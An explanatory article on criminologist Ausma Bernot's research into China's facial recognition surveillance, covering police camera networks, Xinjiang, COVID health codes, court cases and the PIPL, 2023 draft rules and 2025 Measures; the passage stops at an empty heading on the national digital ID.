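# Ausma Bernot on China's governance of facial recognition technology

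## Ausma Bernot's work and the spread of facial recognition in China

Ausma Bernot is a criminologist at Griffith University in Australia who studies surveillance and the governance of technology, much of it in China. Her work covers facial recognition, which is software that turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Chinese police run it on networks of street cameras, while banks, hotels and housing estates have used it to check people's identities. Most of these uses were in place before the laws and rules that now govern them. A general data-protection law took effect in November 2021, draft rules on facial recognition followed in August 2023, and binding Measures have applied since June 2025.

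### Bernot's research

Bernot is a lecturer in technology and crime. She completed her doctorate at Griffith in 2023, according to a biography at FST, an Australian technology media company. Her author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, lists six years of work with forensic science and research organisations, particularly in China, where she saw how national and provincial authorities govern technology. According to the profile, her doctorate examined how surveillance technologies and their social setting affect each other, and it "questions totalisation of surveillance in China", meaning the idea that surveillance takes in everyone and everything.

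In an earlier biography, from 2021, she was asking about the conditions "that allow for the totalisation of surveillance", which comes closer to taking totalisation for granted. Her doubt may have grown as the research went on, but two author biographies are weak evidence that she changed her mind.

Her publications mostly treat facial recognition as part of something larger. In *China's 'surveillance creep'* (September 2021), Bernot, Trauth-Goik and Trevaskes argued that the Chinese government would keep parts of its COVID-19 monitoring and fold them into general surveillance. The article drew on a journal paper in which the three described how authorities had merged separate systems during the pandemic and extended them beyond their original functions.

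Bernot and Trevaskes (2022) argue in *Smart Governance, Smarter Surveillance*, a chapter of the *China Story Yearbook*, that digital public services and surveillance reinforce each other, because the platforms that save citizens a trip to a government office also make them easier to watch. In *Transnational State-Corporate Symbiosis of Public Security*, Bernot (2022) traced the histories of four companies using about 300 documents. She claims that Western suppliers helped build China's surveillance capacity for decades with little restraint from their own governments, which then restricted Chinese firms once those firms began to compete. The Lowy Institute commentary *Digital authoritarianism not just a China problem*, whose writer cites that paper as her own, calls for rules that bind every exporting country.

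The following year, in *Surveillance infrastructure in China*, Trevaskes and Bernot (2023) started from promotional material by the camera maker Hikvision and other firms and identified six ideological concepts. They argue that ideology largely determines which behaviour counts as risky, and therefore what the cameras are for. Bernot has also written about Chinese-made cameras in Australia.

### How the software works

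Facial recognition software first detects the faces in an image, crops them and usually straightens them so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts each cropped face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on large sets of labelled photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

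The software then calculates a score for how close the new template is to a stored one, often by treating the two lists of numbers as arrows in space and measuring the angle between them. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but rejects more genuine ones.

Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether a face belongs to a specific person, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database to find out whose face it is, as when a street camera is used to check passers-by against a police watchlist.

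The same software can produce far more false matches on a street than on a phone. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a million for each comparison. A stranger who picks up a locked phone has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. A street camera that uses the same software to check 100,000 people a day against a watchlist of 1,000 makes 100 million comparisons, and so raises about 100 false alarms every day. A good record at unlocking phones is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on a street.

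People also usually know when they are being verified, since they have to hold up the phone or face the terminal, whereas identification needs no cooperation. In *Inflection Points*, a comparison of facial recognition in the United States and China, Curtis (2020) lists among the technology's attractions that it works at a distance and without the subject's knowledge.

The two uses are still connected. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in a brief for the Brookings Institution, point out that one-to-one checks at banks and gyms give companies high-quality face data, which they can use to make their software more accurate. Police can then use the improved software. On this argument, a harmless use at a gym can contribute to a harmful use elsewhere, even if no one hands over the gym's records.

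### Police cameras

The first Chinese cameras with facial recognition date from the 2008 Beijing Olympics, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Facial recognition in China*, an entry in a French technical encyclopaedia. Two national programmes then spread networked cameras across the country. Skynet covered mainly cities. Its successor, whose name translates as either Sharp Eyes or Snow Bright, extended coverage to villages, entrances and exits, and the junctions between town and country.

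ChinaFile, an online magazine that examined some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to 2020, found the official reasoning for the Sharp Eyes camera programme repeated word for word across documents. Officials argued that better transport and communications allowed people to "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". Bernot and Trevaskes write that in Linyi, where officials first tried the programme, residents could watch live footage on their televisions and report a concern with a button on the remote control. By 2021, they write, the project was mostly complete. They say only that the network "may entail" software that reads number plates and recognises faces.

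There is no agreed count of China's surveillance cameras. Liyanage's *Tyranny of City Brain* cites Chinese media reports from 2017 that Skynet had 20 million. Techniques de l'Ingénieur gives a figure of about 100 million surveillance cameras of all kinds in 2013 and an estimate of more than 700 million by 2025. UNSW BusinessThink's *Mass surveillance, privacy & security* repeats a forecast of 626 million, or nearly one camera for every two people. It also reports that the city of Chongqing had 2.58 million cameras for 15.35 million people in 2019, or about one for every six.

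Much of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. A figure for one police programme leaves out the cameras in shops and lobbies that a national total may include, and some figures are forecasts rather than counts. More importantly, none of these totals separates ordinary cameras from those whose footage goes through matching software.

Another measure of scale is the number of facial images the police store. *Biometric surveillance normalization in China could spread, Brookings warns*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that police bidding papers put the number in storage at any one time at 2.5 billion. China has about 1.4 billion people, so the figure must include many pictures of the same faces and is a poor guide to how many people the police can identify.

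Bernot and Trevaskes describe a category that Chinese police call "target populations", which includes fugitives, drug users, prostitutes and political activists. Once officers place someone in this category, they can follow that person's movements and communications far more closely than anyone else's. One-to-many matching suits this kind of policing well because the software needs a watchlist to search.

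China uses facial recognition most harshly in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. The China Story's *AI Dreams and Authoritarian Nightmares* describes how a government "Strike Hard" campaign turned the region into a testing ground for facial recognition and other tools of social control. Bernot and Trevaskes write that Xinjiang's authorities combine biometric, communications and financial data with predictive software. Visiting a mosque or planning a trip can be enough to trigger a police response, because the systems label such behaviour a sign of extremism.

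Bernot's account of Megvii shows why the role of individual companies is harder to establish. Megvii, founded in Beijing in 2011, makes the facial recognition product Face++. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that a police app used in Xinjiang included Face++, but it amended the report after Megvii denied this. That October the US government still barred Megvii, seven other Chinese companies and 20 government bodies from buying American technology without approval, citing alleged abuses of minorities in the region. Megvii's chief executive described the company's focus as commercial rather than political, but confirmed that 1% of its 2018 revenue came from Xinjiang.

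The claim about the app is therefore weaker than it first looked, but Megvii's dependence on the state is fairly clear. Bernot cites a report that Chinese government entities accounted for 64% of the company's revenue. American pressure may have deepened that dependence. Megvii let its planned Hong Kong share offering lapse and applied to list in Shanghai instead, which Bernot reads as a turn towards the domestic market.

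### Payments, gates and hotels

Outside policing, facial recognition spread mostly as a convenience. According to Bernot and Trevaskes, China was the first country to introduce payment by face for consumer goods. In *FRT Regulation in China*, Lee and Zhou (2025) describe the technology's use in payments, housing, hospitals, banking and transport, and cite press reports of its use in refuse collection and public toilets. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *The use of computerized identity verification and facial recognition technology*, a compilation covering 2019 and 2020, quotes journalists who encountered the technology when collecting medicine, boarding public transport, buying a mobile phone and entering office buildings. One of them also saw it used to shame jaywalkers at busy junctions.

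Many of these uses are verification. A payment terminal or hotel desk checks whether a customer is the person on the account or identity card. A gate at a housing estate is less clear, since it may check one resident's claimed identity or search the templates of all residents. Jaywalking screens are clearly identification, and the people they catch did not agree to take part. The same suppliers often serve both markets, and the cameras can overlap too. Bernot and Trevaskes give non-residents entering a gated community as an example of what software on the Skynet network might detect.

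Bernot and Trevaskes stress that people in many, perhaps most, parts of Chinese society view surveillance technologies positively because they feel safer or get services faster. They add that open opposition carries severe penalties, which makes its absence hard to interpret. Discontent with commercial uses has been easier to voice. In 2024, hotels across the country began to drop face scans. The South China Morning Post's *Not a good look* welcomed the change but noted that opinion on facial recognition cameras remained divided and that worries about its use in finance and transport persisted.

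### COVID-19 and surveillance creep

Surveillance creep, also called function creep, is the reuse of a surveillance system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Bernot, Trauth-Goik and Trevaskes studied an unusually large case of it that arose during the pandemic.

The centrepiece was the health code, a coloured QR code on a person's phone. Bernot and colleagues explain that people applied for one by submitting their national identity number, a selfie for biometric verification, their temperature, any symptoms and their recent travel. Provincial authorities gathered the data and passed them to a national platform, which calculated each person's risk of exposure. A green code let people move freely, an orange code required seven days of isolation at home, and a red code required fourteen. The results were sometimes wrong, and some people suspected that their codes stayed red only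 because they came from Hubei, where the outbreak began.

Facial recognition had a small role in this, verifying users through a selfie that tied the code to its owner. But it left behind a store of faces linked to names, identity numbers and movements, which could be used to identify people. In December 2020 hackers broke into Beijing's health code data and published the selfies of celebrities.

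The three authors feared that the new surveillance capabilities would become permanent. They reported that the State Council, China's highest administrative body, planned to keep some of them for national surveillance, and they expected tighter monitoring of citizens in the long run. They also worried that people would get used to it. They cited a party member in the Guangxi region who suggested in March 2020 using the pandemic system to search for people whom the authorities had previously been unable to find. Bernot and Trevaskes wrote a year later that door-to-door pandemic checks had allowed police to monitor fugitives and migrant workers.

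Hangzhou, the first city to adopt health codes, faced a strong public backlash in May 2020 when its government proposed keeping the app and using it to map residents' lifestyle habits. The 2021 article therefore left the outcome open, saying that much would depend on how the public reacted once the systems were used for purposes other than health.

China dropped most of its pandemic controls in December 2022, and developments since then only partly support the prediction. The state has continued to build new systems. In July 2025, Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* described preparations for a national digital ID that would bring identity verification under government control, while regulators were restricting private face scanning. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) cites COVID control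 and Xinjiang as proof that neighbourhood monitors and surveillance technology work together. However, neither account traces health code data into a police database. A new identity system that does a similar job is weaker evidence of function creep than a new use of the health codes would be.

### How complete the surveillance is

Bernot and Trevaskes give practical reasons for doubting that surveillance in China is total. Systems in different regions often cannot exchange data, staff lack training, and some local governments do not have the resources to do what Beijing asks. In their view, these failings make the effort "much less totalising" than comparisons with Orwell or *Black Mirror* imply. Official instructions support this view, since in September 2021 the Communist Party's commission for law and order was still telling local authorities to deal with blind spots in community surveillance.

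Their chapter is not entirely consistent on this point, since it also describes China's predictive policing as sophisticated enough to put down any social unrest quickly. The systems did not stop people from gathering in November 2022 to protest against the government's COVID policy. The cameras and databases may have mattered more afterwards. Biometric Update's *Surveillance states*, reporting on a study of police purchases and interviews with protesters, describes new surveillance techniques alongside traditional intimidation. Finding protesters afterwards is a more modest power than predicting unrest, and it can work with patchy coverage if a protester passes a working camera at some point.

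The doubt also applies less to target populations and Xinjiang than to China as a whole. Bernot and Trevaskes describe "intimate, 24/7 monitoring" of target populations, and they note no comparable gaps in Xinjiang.

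## What Chinese law asks of companies that scan faces

In 2019, Guo Bing, an associate professor of law, sued Hangzhou Safari Park, a wildlife park in eastern China where he had an annual membership. The park had replaced the fingerprint readers at its entrance with facial recognition, and Guo refused to register his face.

Guo won on narrow grounds. In November 2020 the district court held that the park had broken its contract by changing the entry system, and ordered it to delete Guo's photo and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $158. In April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court added his fingerprints to the deletion order, according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. Ma (2021) reported in China Daily that the compensation stood.

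Accounts differ on how far the first court went beyond contract law. *FRT Regulation in China* says the court found no breach of data protection, because Guo had agreed to a photo when he bought the pass. But the South China Morning Post's *Chinese court orders wildlife park to delete facial recognition data* quotes the court's announcement that collecting the photos "exceeded the legally necessary requirements". The court's own words are better evidence, and they suggest that it was already applying some test of necessity.

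The appeal court refused to rule that the park's face scanning was illegal in itself, as Guo had wanted. State media announced that people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition". However, Shen (2021) pointed out in *China's first facial recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling* that the court never examined whether the park could keep turning away customers who refused face scans.

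Surveys suggest that Guo's complaint was common. *China's internet watchdog unveiled draft rules on face recognition*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a 2019 survey by a Beijing research centre in which 74% of respondents wanted alternatives to face recognition for proving their identity. In a 2021 survey, 75% were concerned about facial recognition and 87% opposed its use in places of business.

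### The Supreme People's Court's provisions

The Supreme People's Court responded with provisions, in force since August 2021, on how judges should decide civil suits over face data. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Facial Recognition Without Consent Is Illegal* (2021) reports that the court acted because some well-known stores were scanning customers without consent to analyse their gender, age and mood for marketing. The court also cited some property managers who had made a face scan the only way into people's homes, which shut out residents whose faces the machine could not verify.

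*FRT Regulation in China* summarises Article 2 as barring businesses from using facial recognition in places such as hotels, shopping malls and airports without legal authority. A company also cannot rely on standard contract terms that give it an irrevocable right to process someone's face indefinitely and to pass that right on to others, and China Justice Observer explains that the person who signed such terms can ask a court to invalidate them. Under Article 10, if a property manager makes face scanning the only way into a building, a resident who objects can ask for another reasonable method, and the courts will back the request.

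### Separate consent and the necessity test

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general data-protection law, followed in November 2021. Article 28 classifies biometric data as sensitive personal information, so a company that wants to scan faces must meet two requirements.

The first requirement is separate consent, under Article 29, which means consent given specifically to one use of data rather than bundled into general terms. A member who signs a gym contract with a clause on face scanning has not given it. The gym has to ask for consent to the face scan separately, and explain why it needs the scan and how it could affect the member.

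The second is the necessity test in Article 28, which allows a company to process sensitive personal information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient necessity, and under strict protective measures. The same test appears in Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), the binding rules now in force.

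A company that relies on consent may scan a person's face only if the scan is necessary and the person has consented. Companies can also process data on other legal grounds. Under Article 13 of the PIPL, for example, a company does not need consent for processing that fulfils a legal duty.

How strict the necessity test is depends on what "sufficient" means. Conventus Law's *Facing the Future*, a commentary on the 2023 draft rules, takes the same phrase in the draft to mean that only facial recognition could achieve the purpose. On that reading, almost every face gate and payment terminal in China would be illegal, since a card or a password does the same job. The courts do not seem to have applied the test that strictly.

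### A gate with no other way in

Consent to a face scan is hardest to assess when people who refuse can't get home. The Tianjin First Intermediate People's Court dealt with almost exactly this situation in *Gu Cheng v. Lanzhou Chengguan Property Services* (2022).

Gu lived in a large apartment complex in Tianjin where the property manager had switched on a face gate in February 2020. He let the manager take his face data when he moved in, but later objected several times to the gate being the only way through. The manager replied that the owners' committee had approved the system and that pandemic control required it. The first court sided with the manager, partly because Gu had no evidence that anyone had leaked or misused his data.

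The appeal court reversed that decision. It said the case concerned the protection of personal information rather than privacy, and it did not require Gu to show that his data had leaked. Applying Article 10 of the Supreme People's Court's provisions, it held that a manager cannot cite "smart" management to refuse another way in, and that the committee's approval did not bind a resident who objected. The manager had produced no evidence that any rule required face scans during the pandemic. The court gave the manager five days to delete Gu's face data, give him another way in and pay his legal fees of 6,200 yuan.

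Gu won, but the gate stayed. The court considered the system lawful because residents had agreed to it and it made the complex safer and entry quicker. It also treated Gu's original consent as real, although he presumably could not have moved in without giving it. The judgment therefore protects a resident's right to withdraw consent later. It does not help residents who never complain, and those who worry about annoying the property manager may well stay silent.

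The court relied on the Civil Code and the 2021 provisions, not on the PIPL, so the case is only indirect evidence of how judges would apply the separate consent requirement.

### The 2023 draft

On 8 August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and personal data, published draft rules on facial recognition. The public had until 7 September to comment (Akin Gump, *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Draft Policy on Facial Recognition*, 2023).

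The draft was tougher than the PIPL in several places. It repeated the necessity test and the general requirement of separate consent, but Article 4 added that companies should favour a non-biometric method, such as a key, card or password, if it could achieve the same purpose.

Article 6 banned the equipment from places where it could invade people's privacy, such as public bathrooms and changing rooms. Conventus Law's translation also lists "hotels", which probably means guest rooms, since Article 9 assumes that hotels may scan guests who agree to it. According to China Services Info's *Cyberspace regulator seeks public opinions on facial technology security*, Article 9 barred hotels, banks, stations, airports, museums and similar businesses from forcing or misleading people into a face scan for the sake of doing business or improving service, unless existing law required one.

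Article 11 barred companies from using facial recognition to analyse someone's race, ethnicity, religion, health or social class. But the exceptions were broad. Global Times' *China mulls first nationwide comprehensive guidelines for use of facial recognition technology* lists individual consent, emergencies, national security and public safety.

Any user of the technology that stored facial data on more than 10,000 people would also have had to file with a CAC office at city level or above within 30 working days. The filing would have had to explain why the processing was necessary and include an impact assessment.

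### What changed in the 2025 Measures

The final Measures, which the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 June and keep much of the draft. Consent must still be separate, and parents must give it for children under 14. Companies must also carry out an impact assessment in advance, put up signs in public places, and keep the equipment out of guest rooms, baths, changing rooms and toilets. The table shows the main differences.

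| Subject | 2023 draft | 2025 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Filing with the regulator | Above 10,000 people | From 100,000 people |
| Methods other than face scanning | Preferred where they do the same job | Available to anyone who refuses a scan |
| Inferring ethnicity, religion, health or class | Banned, with exceptions | No specific rule |
| Identifying people at a distance in public | Only for security or emergencies | No specific rule |
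| Place of storage | No specific rule | On the device, with exceptions |
| Suppliers of the technology | Covered | Covered only when they process faces themselves |
| Research and algorithm training | No exemption | Exempt |

Most of these changes favour companies. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) says one aim of the revisions was to avoid restraining the technology excessively. *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* (Gong and Luo, 2025) notes that the final text redefined the rules' scope. The final text also dropped, among other details, an annual security assessment of the equipment and a rule that face scanning could assist but not replace a human check in matters such as real estate transactions.

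The change on alternatives probably matters most in daily life. Under the draft, a company with a workable card system would have had to explain why it was scanning faces. Under Article 10 of the Measures, it can scan anyone who is willing, provided that others have a reasonable and convenient alternative. The Measures no longer directly state the draft's preference for other methods, but Article 4 still requires companies to choose the method with the least impact on individuals, and a strict regulator could use that to restore some of the preference.

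Dropping the draft's limit on inference makes only a limited difference to companies. Religion and health are sensitive information under Article 28 of the PIPL, so a shop that guessed at either from customers' faces would still need a specific purpose and sufficient necessity. The draft would also have allowed the analysis with consent. The change is more worrying for ethnicity, because China Justice Observer's *Case Study* (2021) does not include it among the examples of sensitive information from Article 28, although "specific identities" might cover it.

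Under a new exemption in Article 2, the Measures do not apply to processing faces for research and development or for training algorithms. The introduction to the English translation, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this a loophole that allows "apparently unrestricted use". That seems too strong. The exemption covers only the Measures, and a regulator's rules cannot override the PIPL, which is a national law, so a developer still needs a legal basis and sufficient necessity. The developer does escape the Measures' more specific duties, such as storage on the device and filing. This is a significant gap if, as Peterson and Hoffman argue, face data from banks and gyms helps improve software that the police later use.

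The Measures have stricter storage rules than the draft. Article 8 requires companies to keep face data on the scanning device and not send it over the internet, unless the person separately consents or the law provides otherwise. The Measures also require companies to make it easy to withdraw consent.

Article 11, which has a counterpart in the draft, encourages companies to check identities through national systems instead of building their own face databases. This should leave fewer private databases for hackers to steal, but it also makes the state more central to ordinary transactions. According to Biometric Update, people register for the new national online ID with an identity card and a face scan, using an app developed by the Ministry of Public Security. Bernot and Trevaskes, writing before the draft appeared, observed that aspects of smart surveillance were being "written into national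 development goals and law". Article 11 fits that description fairly well, even though the rules around it restrict companies.

### An invented example: 12,000 residents

Suppose a property manager stores facial data on a housing estate's 12,000 residents so that they can walk through the gates. The rules in this example are those of the 2025 Measures.

The property manager first needs a specific purpose for scanning faces, such as letting residents in. It must then ask each resident for consent to the face scan, separately from the lease or service contract. If courts follow the Tianjin judgment, a vote by the owners' committee cannot replace each resident's consent. For children under 14, the manager must ask a parent or guardian.

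If residents refuse to have their faces scanned at the gate, the property manager must give them another way in that is reasonable, convenient and fast. A key card for the same gate would meet that standard, but a side entrance staffed only until 6 p.m. probably would not.

The manager could argue that Article 10 does not apply to a gate that searches all 12,000 templates. The article concerns identity verification, which the Measures define as one-to-one comparison, while a gate like this performs identification. I don't expect the argument to succeed, because the Supreme People's Court's provisions cover any building where a face scan is the only way in, whichever kind of matching the gate uses.

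Before switching on the face-scanning gates, the property manager must assess whether the scanning is lawful and necessary, how it affects residents, what harm a data leak could cause, and whether the safeguards match the risk. The manager must keep the assessment report for at least three years. Using the cameras later to record when cleaners arrive for work would require a new assessment, because the purpose would have changed.

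The templates should be stored in the gate terminals. Sending them over the internet to a supplier's cloud service would require a further separate consent from each resident, unless another law allowed it. Even an office server with no internet connection, roughly what the Tianjin manager had, may not comply, because the Measures define the device as the terminal that does the recognising.

With 12,000 faces, the manager would have had to file under the draft, which set the threshold at 10,000, but it does not have to under the Measures, which set it at 100,000. If the company ran nine estates of this size, it would hold 108,000 faces and would presumably have to file, since the duty falls on the company that decides how to process the data and not on each site.

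### Enforcement

Regulators were punishing companies for face scanning before any of these rules existed. According to China Justice Observer, Chu Xia found 422 administrative penalty cases by searching a legal database for "facial recognition", in an analysis published by the Supreme People's Court's Judicial Case Academy. All of the cases predate the PIPL.

The number is weaker evidence of enforcement than it seems, because it comes from a keyword search and the summary describes only 29 of the cases. In all 29, real estate developers used cameras to capture and compare the faces of visitors to their sales offices. Some developers told visitors nothing, while others posted a notice that left out the real purpose or obtained consent without explaining how they would use the data. Regulators relied mainly on consumer protection law. The South China Morning Post's *Increasing use of facial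 recognition technology in China faces backlash* reports a similar case in Ningbo, where the market regulator fined three property firms in 2021 for illegally acquiring customers' facial information.

These cases show that local regulators were willing to act against covert scanning in one industry. They are weak evidence of how regulators would treat scanning at gates, payment terminals or offices, where people know they are being scanned and the dispute is over whether they could refuse.

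Companies now face much larger potential penalties, though the Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. Conventus Law notes that fines under the PIPL can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue, and that regulators can suspend a business. Private lawsuits are a much smaller threat. Guo received 1,038 yuan and Gu recovered his legal fees, so neither case would give a large company much financial reason to change its systems.

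In 2025 regulators began to set up routine supervision. Bird & Bird's July 2025 update, *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection*, reports that the CAC's Shanghai office told local companies how to file under the Measures. The CAC also published its first list of inspection items for businesses, with personal information protection as a main focus. Filing will bring the largest holders of face data to the regulator's attention. The manager with 12,000 faces will not appear in those files, so the CAC would learn that a gate offers no alternative to face scanning only through an inspection or a resident's complaint.

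## How far the rules reach the police and other state bodies

Critics often say that China's rules on facial recognition restrain companies but leave the state largely free to watch people. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 made a version of this argument in *What does China's new data protection law mean for users' privacy?*, shortly after the PIPL passed in 2021. Journalists and commentators said much the same about the 2023 draft. Bernot did not originate the argument. Her chapter with Trevaskes treats law as one way the Chinese state extends surveillance, but it does not discuss the PIPL and appeared before the draft.

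The argument has four premises:

1. State bodies can process face data without consent, and often without telling anyone.
2. The law permits cameras in public places for the sake of public security.
3. The 2023 draft lifted several of its limits for national security.
4. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the 2025 Measures.

The first two premises come from the law. The third concerns a draft that has since changed, and the fourth is a fact about who signed the final rules.

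### Consent and notice

Article 13 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) lists several grounds for processing personal data, including consent and processing that is "necessary for the performance of statutory duties or obligations". An organisation that relies on the statutory duties ground does not need consent, and this exemption seems to include the separate consent that Article 29 otherwise requires for face data. Investigating crime is a statutory duty of the police, so officers can search a database for a suspect's face without the suspect's consent.

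State bodies must normally tell people when they process their data. But Article 35 of the PIPL lifts this duty where the law requires confidentiality, or where notice "will hinder the state organs from performing their statutory duties". The article names no outside body to judge whether notice would be a hindrance, so presumably the police decide for themselves. Under Article 45, people also lose the right to see their data in these cases. Someone the police have wrongly put on a watchlist may therefore have no way of finding out. Article 37 extends these exceptions to organisations outside the government proper that the law authorises to manage public affairs.

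ARTICLE 19 calls these exceptions "overbroad and vague". It also says that officials must ordinarily obtain consent, but Article 35 of the law mentions only notice, so the law is weaker on this point than ARTICLE 19 supposed.

The missing consent requirement is not very damning by itself, because police could not keep a watchlist of fugitives if each one had to agree to be on it. The limits that take the place of consent matter more, and the PIPL has some. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies. Article 34 confines them to their legal powers and procedures, and forbids them to exceed "the scope and limits necessary to perform their statutory duties". An officer who used a police database to track a former partner would clearly be breaking Article 34. The rights group ARTICLE 19 therefore goes too far when it says the law has no room for limits on the security sector.

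Enforcement is the weaker part of these rules. The *Personal Information Protection Law*, as translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, has two separate systems of penalties. Article 66 lets regulators fine companies and suspend their business. When a state body breaks the law, Article 68 calls for its superior or a data protection regulator to order it to correct the violation, and for the officials responsible to be disciplined.

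The lack of an independent supervisor matters more than the lack of fines, which probably matters little because a fine on a police force would mostly move public money around. Article 60 makes government departments responsible for data protection within their own fields, which may leave the Ministry of Public Security supervising much of what the police do. The CAC could in principle step in, but the 29 penalty cases that China Justice Observer described all involved property developers. A published correction order against a police force would be much better evidence that Article 34 works than its wording.

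*China's emerging data protection framework*, an academic article on the PIPL and the Data Security Law, concludes that the PIPL does not create "meaningful constraints on data collection and use by the state". That is too strong as a description of the law's text, but it may well be right about the law's effect.

### Cameras in public places

Article 26 of the PIPL allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only when they are necessary for public security, and requires prominent signs. Article 13 of the 2025 Measures sets the same condition for facial recognition equipment. These provisions and the statutory duty ground in Article 13 of the PIPL form the public security exception, which lets the police collect and use face data without consent.

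The condition restricts companies much more than the police, whose job is to maintain public security. A shop that wants to study its customers' faces cannot easily claim that purpose.

Under Article 26, the images "can only be used for the purpose of maintaining public security" unless there is separate consent. This would stop a city from selling footage to advertisers. It would not obviously stop police from identifying people at a protest with a camera installed to prevent bicycle theft, because they could describe both uses as public security. The law therefore limits surveillance creep from security into commerce much better than creep from one kind of policing to another.

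The State Council's *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), which took effect in April 2025, set more detailed rules. They cover cameras that local governments put up in streets and squares, and those that businesses and institutions run in places such as malls, schools, hospitals and stations. Operators must record who looks at footage and why, and must keep cameras out of hotel rooms, dormitories and toilets. Under Article 20, state bodies that retrieve footage must follow legal procedures and take no more than their duties require.

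These constraints are more specific than anything in the PIPL. But the regulations define a video system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores images, and don't mention analysing them. Faces come up only in Article 22, which requires operators to protect them when footage is made public. An officer who runs stored footage through face-matching software is subject to the PIPL's general limits, but the regulations have no specific rule about when such a search is justified.

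The police also enforce the regulations. They can fine a business up to 20,000 yuan, about $2,760, for putting a camera in a changing room. When the police break the rules, Article 32 makes a higher police authority or another competent department responsible for ordering a correction and disciplining those involved. Anyone may report police misconduct, but people can only report misuse they know about.

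### The exceptions in the 2023 draft

Article 10 of the draft covered identifying people at a distance without their noticing, the use of facial recognition most typical of policing. In Conventus Law's translation, such identification had to be necessary for "national security, public safety" or the protection of people and property in an emergency. Article 11 restricted the analysis of race, ethnicity and religion.

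Accounts of the exceptions to Article 11 differ. Conventus Law's translation mentions only "statutory conditions" and individual consent, while Global Times, a state-run newspaper, lists national security and public safety as well. *China to tighten the rules on use of facial recognition technology* (South China Morning Post) and *China wants to limit facial recognition use, with exceptions* (Mendoza, 2023) also report a national security exception, so the Global Times version is probably right.

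Mendoza writes that the draft left use for national security "wide open". Zhou (2023), in *Did China Undertake to Limit the Use of Face Recognition?*, an opinion piece in the magazine Bitter Winter, goes too far in saying that the police could overcome every limitation by citing national security. In Conventus Law's account, neither the ban on equipment in bathrooms and changing rooms nor the necessity test had such an exception. But Zhou is right about the two limits that mattered most for policing. Zhou mainly feared that police would keep using the technology to identify Uyghurs, which is reasonable given how the authorities have used it in Xinjiang.

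The premise is also out of date, because the final Measures dropped both limits along with their exceptions. Under the draft, a police force that sorted faces by ethnicity would at least have had to claim that national security or public safety required it. Now it only has to meet the general requirements of necessity and legal authority. On this point, the critics have a stronger case against the final rules than they had against the draft.

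### The ministry's signature

The director of the CAC and the Minister of Public Security both signed the Measures. A critic could add that the CAC published the draft, the ministry then joined as co-issuer, and the final version omitted the draft's limits on remote identification and ethnic analysis.

This suggests, but does not show, that the ministry removed them. Many of the other cuts benefited companies. Baker McKenzie says the revisions were partly meant to avoid restraining the technology too much, which could also explain these cuts.

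The ministry also has an innocent reason to be involved. Article 16 gives the police a role in inspecting how organisations use facial recognition, and a local police chief is probably more likely to respect rules signed by the minister than rules from the internet regulator alone. The Measures do not exempt the police by name, and they apply to any "organization or individual" that decides for itself why and how to process personal data.

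The reply answers the suspicion about motives fairly well. It is less convincing on oversight, because Article 16 assigns inspections to the CAC, the police and other government departments, and to no one independent of them.

### Hotel check-in

Hotels began to drop face scans at check-in in 2024, a year before the Measures took effect, so routine face scans can end without a new law on facial recognition.

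However, the police lost little information as a result. Hotels can check guests against their identity cards by eye, and they still keep registration records. Bernot and Trevaskes mention hotels in Guizhou province reporting such records through WeChat groups that the police used to communicate with local people. Police who receive these records know who is staying where, whether or not the hotel scanned their faces.

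Check-in also involves verifying identity, and an ID card can easily replace a face scan for that purpose. A street camera that searches for people on a watchlist is harder to replace. The hotel change is good evidence that compulsory scans can be ended when they are unpopular and add little, but weak evidence that the police would give up a system they depend on.

### How company data and software reach the police

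Company and state surveillance overlap in practice, although the argument tends to treat them as separate. Under the 2025 camera regulations, for example, the operator of a shopping mall must install cameras in areas that matter for public security, tell the local police how many there are and where, and keep the footage for at least 30 days. If there is a robbery, officers can retrieve the footage under Article 20 and compare the faces in it with their own database. Shoppers don't have to consent at any stage. If the operator ran the same comparison to recognise returning customers, it would need separate consent from each of them.

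The police can obtain other kinds of data too. Article 23 of the PIPL normally requires separate consent before one organisation passes personal data to another, but a company with a legal duty to disclose can rely on Article 13 instead. The law firm Linklaters says more generally in *Data Protected PRC* that disclosure duties under Chinese law override data protection law.

Bernot and Trevaskes describe a less formal arrangement in rural Guizhou, where police subsidised residents' surveillance cameras to reduce blind spots. Households own the cameras, but the police had a part in the decision to install them.

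The overlap also means that rules for companies protect people from the state to some extent. The police cannot get face data from a company that never collected it or has already deleted it. If a property manager gives half the residents key cards instead of scanning their faces, an officer can ask for face templates only for the other half. This is probably the best reason for someone who worries only about the government to care about the company rules.

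Software and money move between the two sectors as well. IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* reports on research that found that when local police bought facial recognition, protests became less common and the companies that supplied it became more innovative. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that companies working with larger surveillance camera networks did better on later measures of innovation, presumably because they had more data. Peterson and Hoffman describe how commercial data benefits police software. Police contracts may therefore benefit commercial products too.

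### The national digital ID

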